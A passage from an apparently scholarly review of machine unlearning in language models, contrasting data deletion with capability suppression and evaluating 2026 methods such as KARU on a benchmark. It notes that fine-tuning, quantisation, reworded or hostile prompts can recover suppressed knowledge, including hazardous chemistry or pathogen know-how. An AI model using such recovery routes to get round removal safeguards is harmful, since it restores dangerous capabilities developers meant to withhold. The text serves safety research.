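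Bogen and colleagues come close to Yoon and colleagues' position, remarking that suppression methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning and look more like alignment. But they keep the wider use of the word because researchers already use it that way, and they focus on warning policymakers that removal and suppression are different goals.

### Objections and replies

Yoon and colleagues answer five objections. The first is that policy-driven removal is what people need, because it deals with unsafe answers and damaging claims, and a developer can often do it without access to the training data. They agree, but reply that the name "unlearning" implies a guarantee that such work doesn't offer. This seems right, and researchers would lose little by changing the name. WMDP, for example, would have the same questions and results if everyone described it as a test of capability suppression.

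Another objection is that it may be enough for a model not to answer. Yoon and colleagues accept this when the goal is only to control outputs, but point out that fine-tuning, quantisation or a reworded prompt can bring the material back. How much that matters depends on what the person requesting removal wants. Bogen and colleagues think output suppression is often what interested parties care about, and they note that in 2019 the EU's highest court required Google to delist results only on its versions for member states, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. But suppression may not be a relevant remedy if the complaint is that a company used someone's data without consent.

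The objection that retraining is infeasible is harder to answer for those who define unlearning by comparison with a retrained model. They reply that a definition can be correct even if checking it is impractical, and that researchers should use the best available proxy and say what it approximates. They suggest retraining only the fine-tuning stage, running a smaller study, or going back to the last checkpoint saved before the model saw the forget set.

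These proxies work well when the forget set was added late in training, as in TOFU. They work badly for facts from pretraining, which may be scattered through the whole run, so that no useful earlier copy of the model exists. Under the narrow definition, most work on pretraining knowledge could be called unlearning only by making an assumption that nobody can test. Yoon and colleagues would probably accept this, since they would rather researchers describe a different goal honestly than claim deletion without a reference. But the word would then apply mainly to experiments on material that researchers had added themselves.

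Some people object that the retrained model is the wrong reference, because it may make up an answer or still know the fact from another source. Yoon and colleagues reply that unlearning guarantees neither accuracy nor silence, and that anyone who wants a model to stay silent about something it could learn from authorised data is asking for a policy rather than unlearning. This is a good answer for hazardous knowledge, where the aim is a policy anyway.

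The reply is weaker for privacy, where the definition originated. Bogen and colleagues describe a company that removes a person's records and then retrains its model. A user gives the new model some public details about that person, and it infers something sensitive about their health from what it learned about similar people. The person's privacy suffers even though the deletion was complete. California's privacy regulators count such inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile. Matching the retrained reference might therefore not satisfy the laws that motivated the research, even if everybody used the word correctly.

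The last suggestion is to keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise if each qualifier comes with a guarantee and a baseline. They are wary because papers sometimes motivate their work with data deletion and then report success as a score close to zero on questions about the forgotten material, which a label alone would not prevent. Their acceptance of qualifiers removes most of the dispute about the word, because they mainly want the claim and the test to match. Keeping the umbrella term is also more realistic than narrowing the word, since many papers and benchmarks already use the wider sense.

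### The case for capability targets

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, explain why safety researchers want unlearning to target something other than data. They use the word broadly, to mean making a system forget knowledge or behaviours demonstrated by a set of examples without changing its performance on unrelated tasks. This goal does not include retraining.

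They say that a piece of knowledge, such as one fact, is usually fairly localised in a model, whereas a capability comes from combining many pieces, perhaps from different fields. A model that has lost a particular route for making a chemical might work it out again from the ordinary chemistry it kept. The capability must therefore be removed even if no particular data taught it, unlike the skill in the case of the mathematical solutions, which had to be removed because particular data taught it.

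Barez and colleagues describe targets that are progressively harder to trace to their sources. Single training examples are the easiest to trace. General knowledge spread over many examples is harder. Knowledge whose danger depends on the user, such as details of a software flaw that security staff need and attackers want, is harder still. The hardest are abilities that arise when basic skills combine, such as using language understanding and reasoning together to solve complicated problems.

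They also expect developers to redefine a target several times as they discover new ways for a harmful capability to appear. This supports Yoon and colleagues' claim that such targets are matters of policy, because a fixed list of training texts would not need revising after each new attack.

The paper supports capability targets only up to a point. Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning is most viable for removing specific data and fundamentally limited for controlling capabilities, and they recommend developing other approaches to capability control. One reason is that safety can depend on the dangerous knowledge. For example, a model that no longer understands security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them. They also raise the concern that models which have unlearned dangerous chemistry may find new synthesis routes that are harder to detect, but they offer no experiment to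 support this.

Bogen and colleagues raise a problem that no choice of target would solve. A user may already have most of a recipe for a toxic molecule and need only one detail of a single reaction, and that detail is harmless by itself. The danger then comes from combining what the user knows with what the model says, and a developer can only change the model.

### Two proposals from 2026

Sasaki and colleagues avoid listing dangerous material. Their Exclusive Unlearning method keeps one subject and unlearns text that the model writes itself, so it has no forget set in the usual sense. They also tried unlearning text from Wikipedia and the Pile, a large mixed collection, but the model's own text gave the strongest forgetting.

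A developer who specifies only what to keep must still decide what to permit, though for a medical assistant that is much easier than foreseeing every harmful question. The line between what is kept and what is forgotten is still blurred. After unlearning everything except medicine, the smallest Llama model answered 41% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 59% before and about 25% for guessing. Many of the general questions it could still answer were about health or biology. Sasaki and colleagues explain that the model represents these close to the medical material, while the harmful questions in their tests lie far away. A harmful question about medicine, such as how to hide an overdose, would presumably lie much closer, so their results may not apply to it.

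*What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the target very narrowly. (This is a third Xu, who led neither survey.) Asked for the title of Stephen King's first published novel, a model might reply, "Stephen King's first published novel is Carrie." Only "Carrie" reveals the fact, and the rest is ordinary English that the model should keep. The paper defines the target, which it calls a knowledge association, as the probabilities the model gives to every possible next token at the point where the fact first appears. After unlearning, these should ideally match the probabilities of a model retrained without the forget set.

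Nobody has that model, so their method, KARU, uses two substitutes. The first is reinforcement learning, with a reward of −1 for tokens that reveal the forgotten fact and +1 for tokens that belong to a refusal, and the reverse for questions in the retain set. The second is to flatten the probabilities at the position where the fact is revealed. To justify the flattening, they show that the original model is much less certain about invented facts, which it can't have learned, than about facts it has memorised.

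Invented facts are a sensible stand-in for a subject missing from a model's training data, but a poor one for a famous novel, which a model retrained without a few articles about King could still describe. Rewarding refusal also makes an assumption about the reference, taken from earlier work that treats refusal as the desired behaviour. In effect, the definition describes data deletion but the training produces suppression, the mismatch that Yoon and colleagues criticise.

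The tests don't use a retrained model for comparison either. These are some of the results on RWKU, the benchmark of famous people, for Llama 3 8B. Lower is better in the first three columns of scores:

| Method | Blanks filled in | Questions answered | Hostile prompts | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.6 | 70.3 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 64.6 | 68.5 | 79.8 |
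| Negative preference optimisation | 38.7 | 22.9 | 33.0 | 72.1 |
| RULE | 32.7 | 23.7 | 41.1 | 71.9 |
| KARU | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.0 | 71.1 |

RULE and KARU use the same reinforcement learning algorithm here, so KARU's improvement over RULE probably comes from concentrating on the revealing tokens. KARU does best on fill-in-the-blank tests and plain questions, but hostile prompts recover about three times as much as plain questions, and against hostile prompts KARU is no better than negative preference optimisation. The bare instruction that Jin and colleagues tried on the same model had a lower average on these three tests, although it damaged neighbouring facts much more and the two set-ups differ slightly.

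Xu, Qu and colleagues consider only facts about people and other named things, and find the revealing tokens with software that recognises names. No single token reveals instructions for growing a pathogen, so the definition would need substantial changes to cover a capability.
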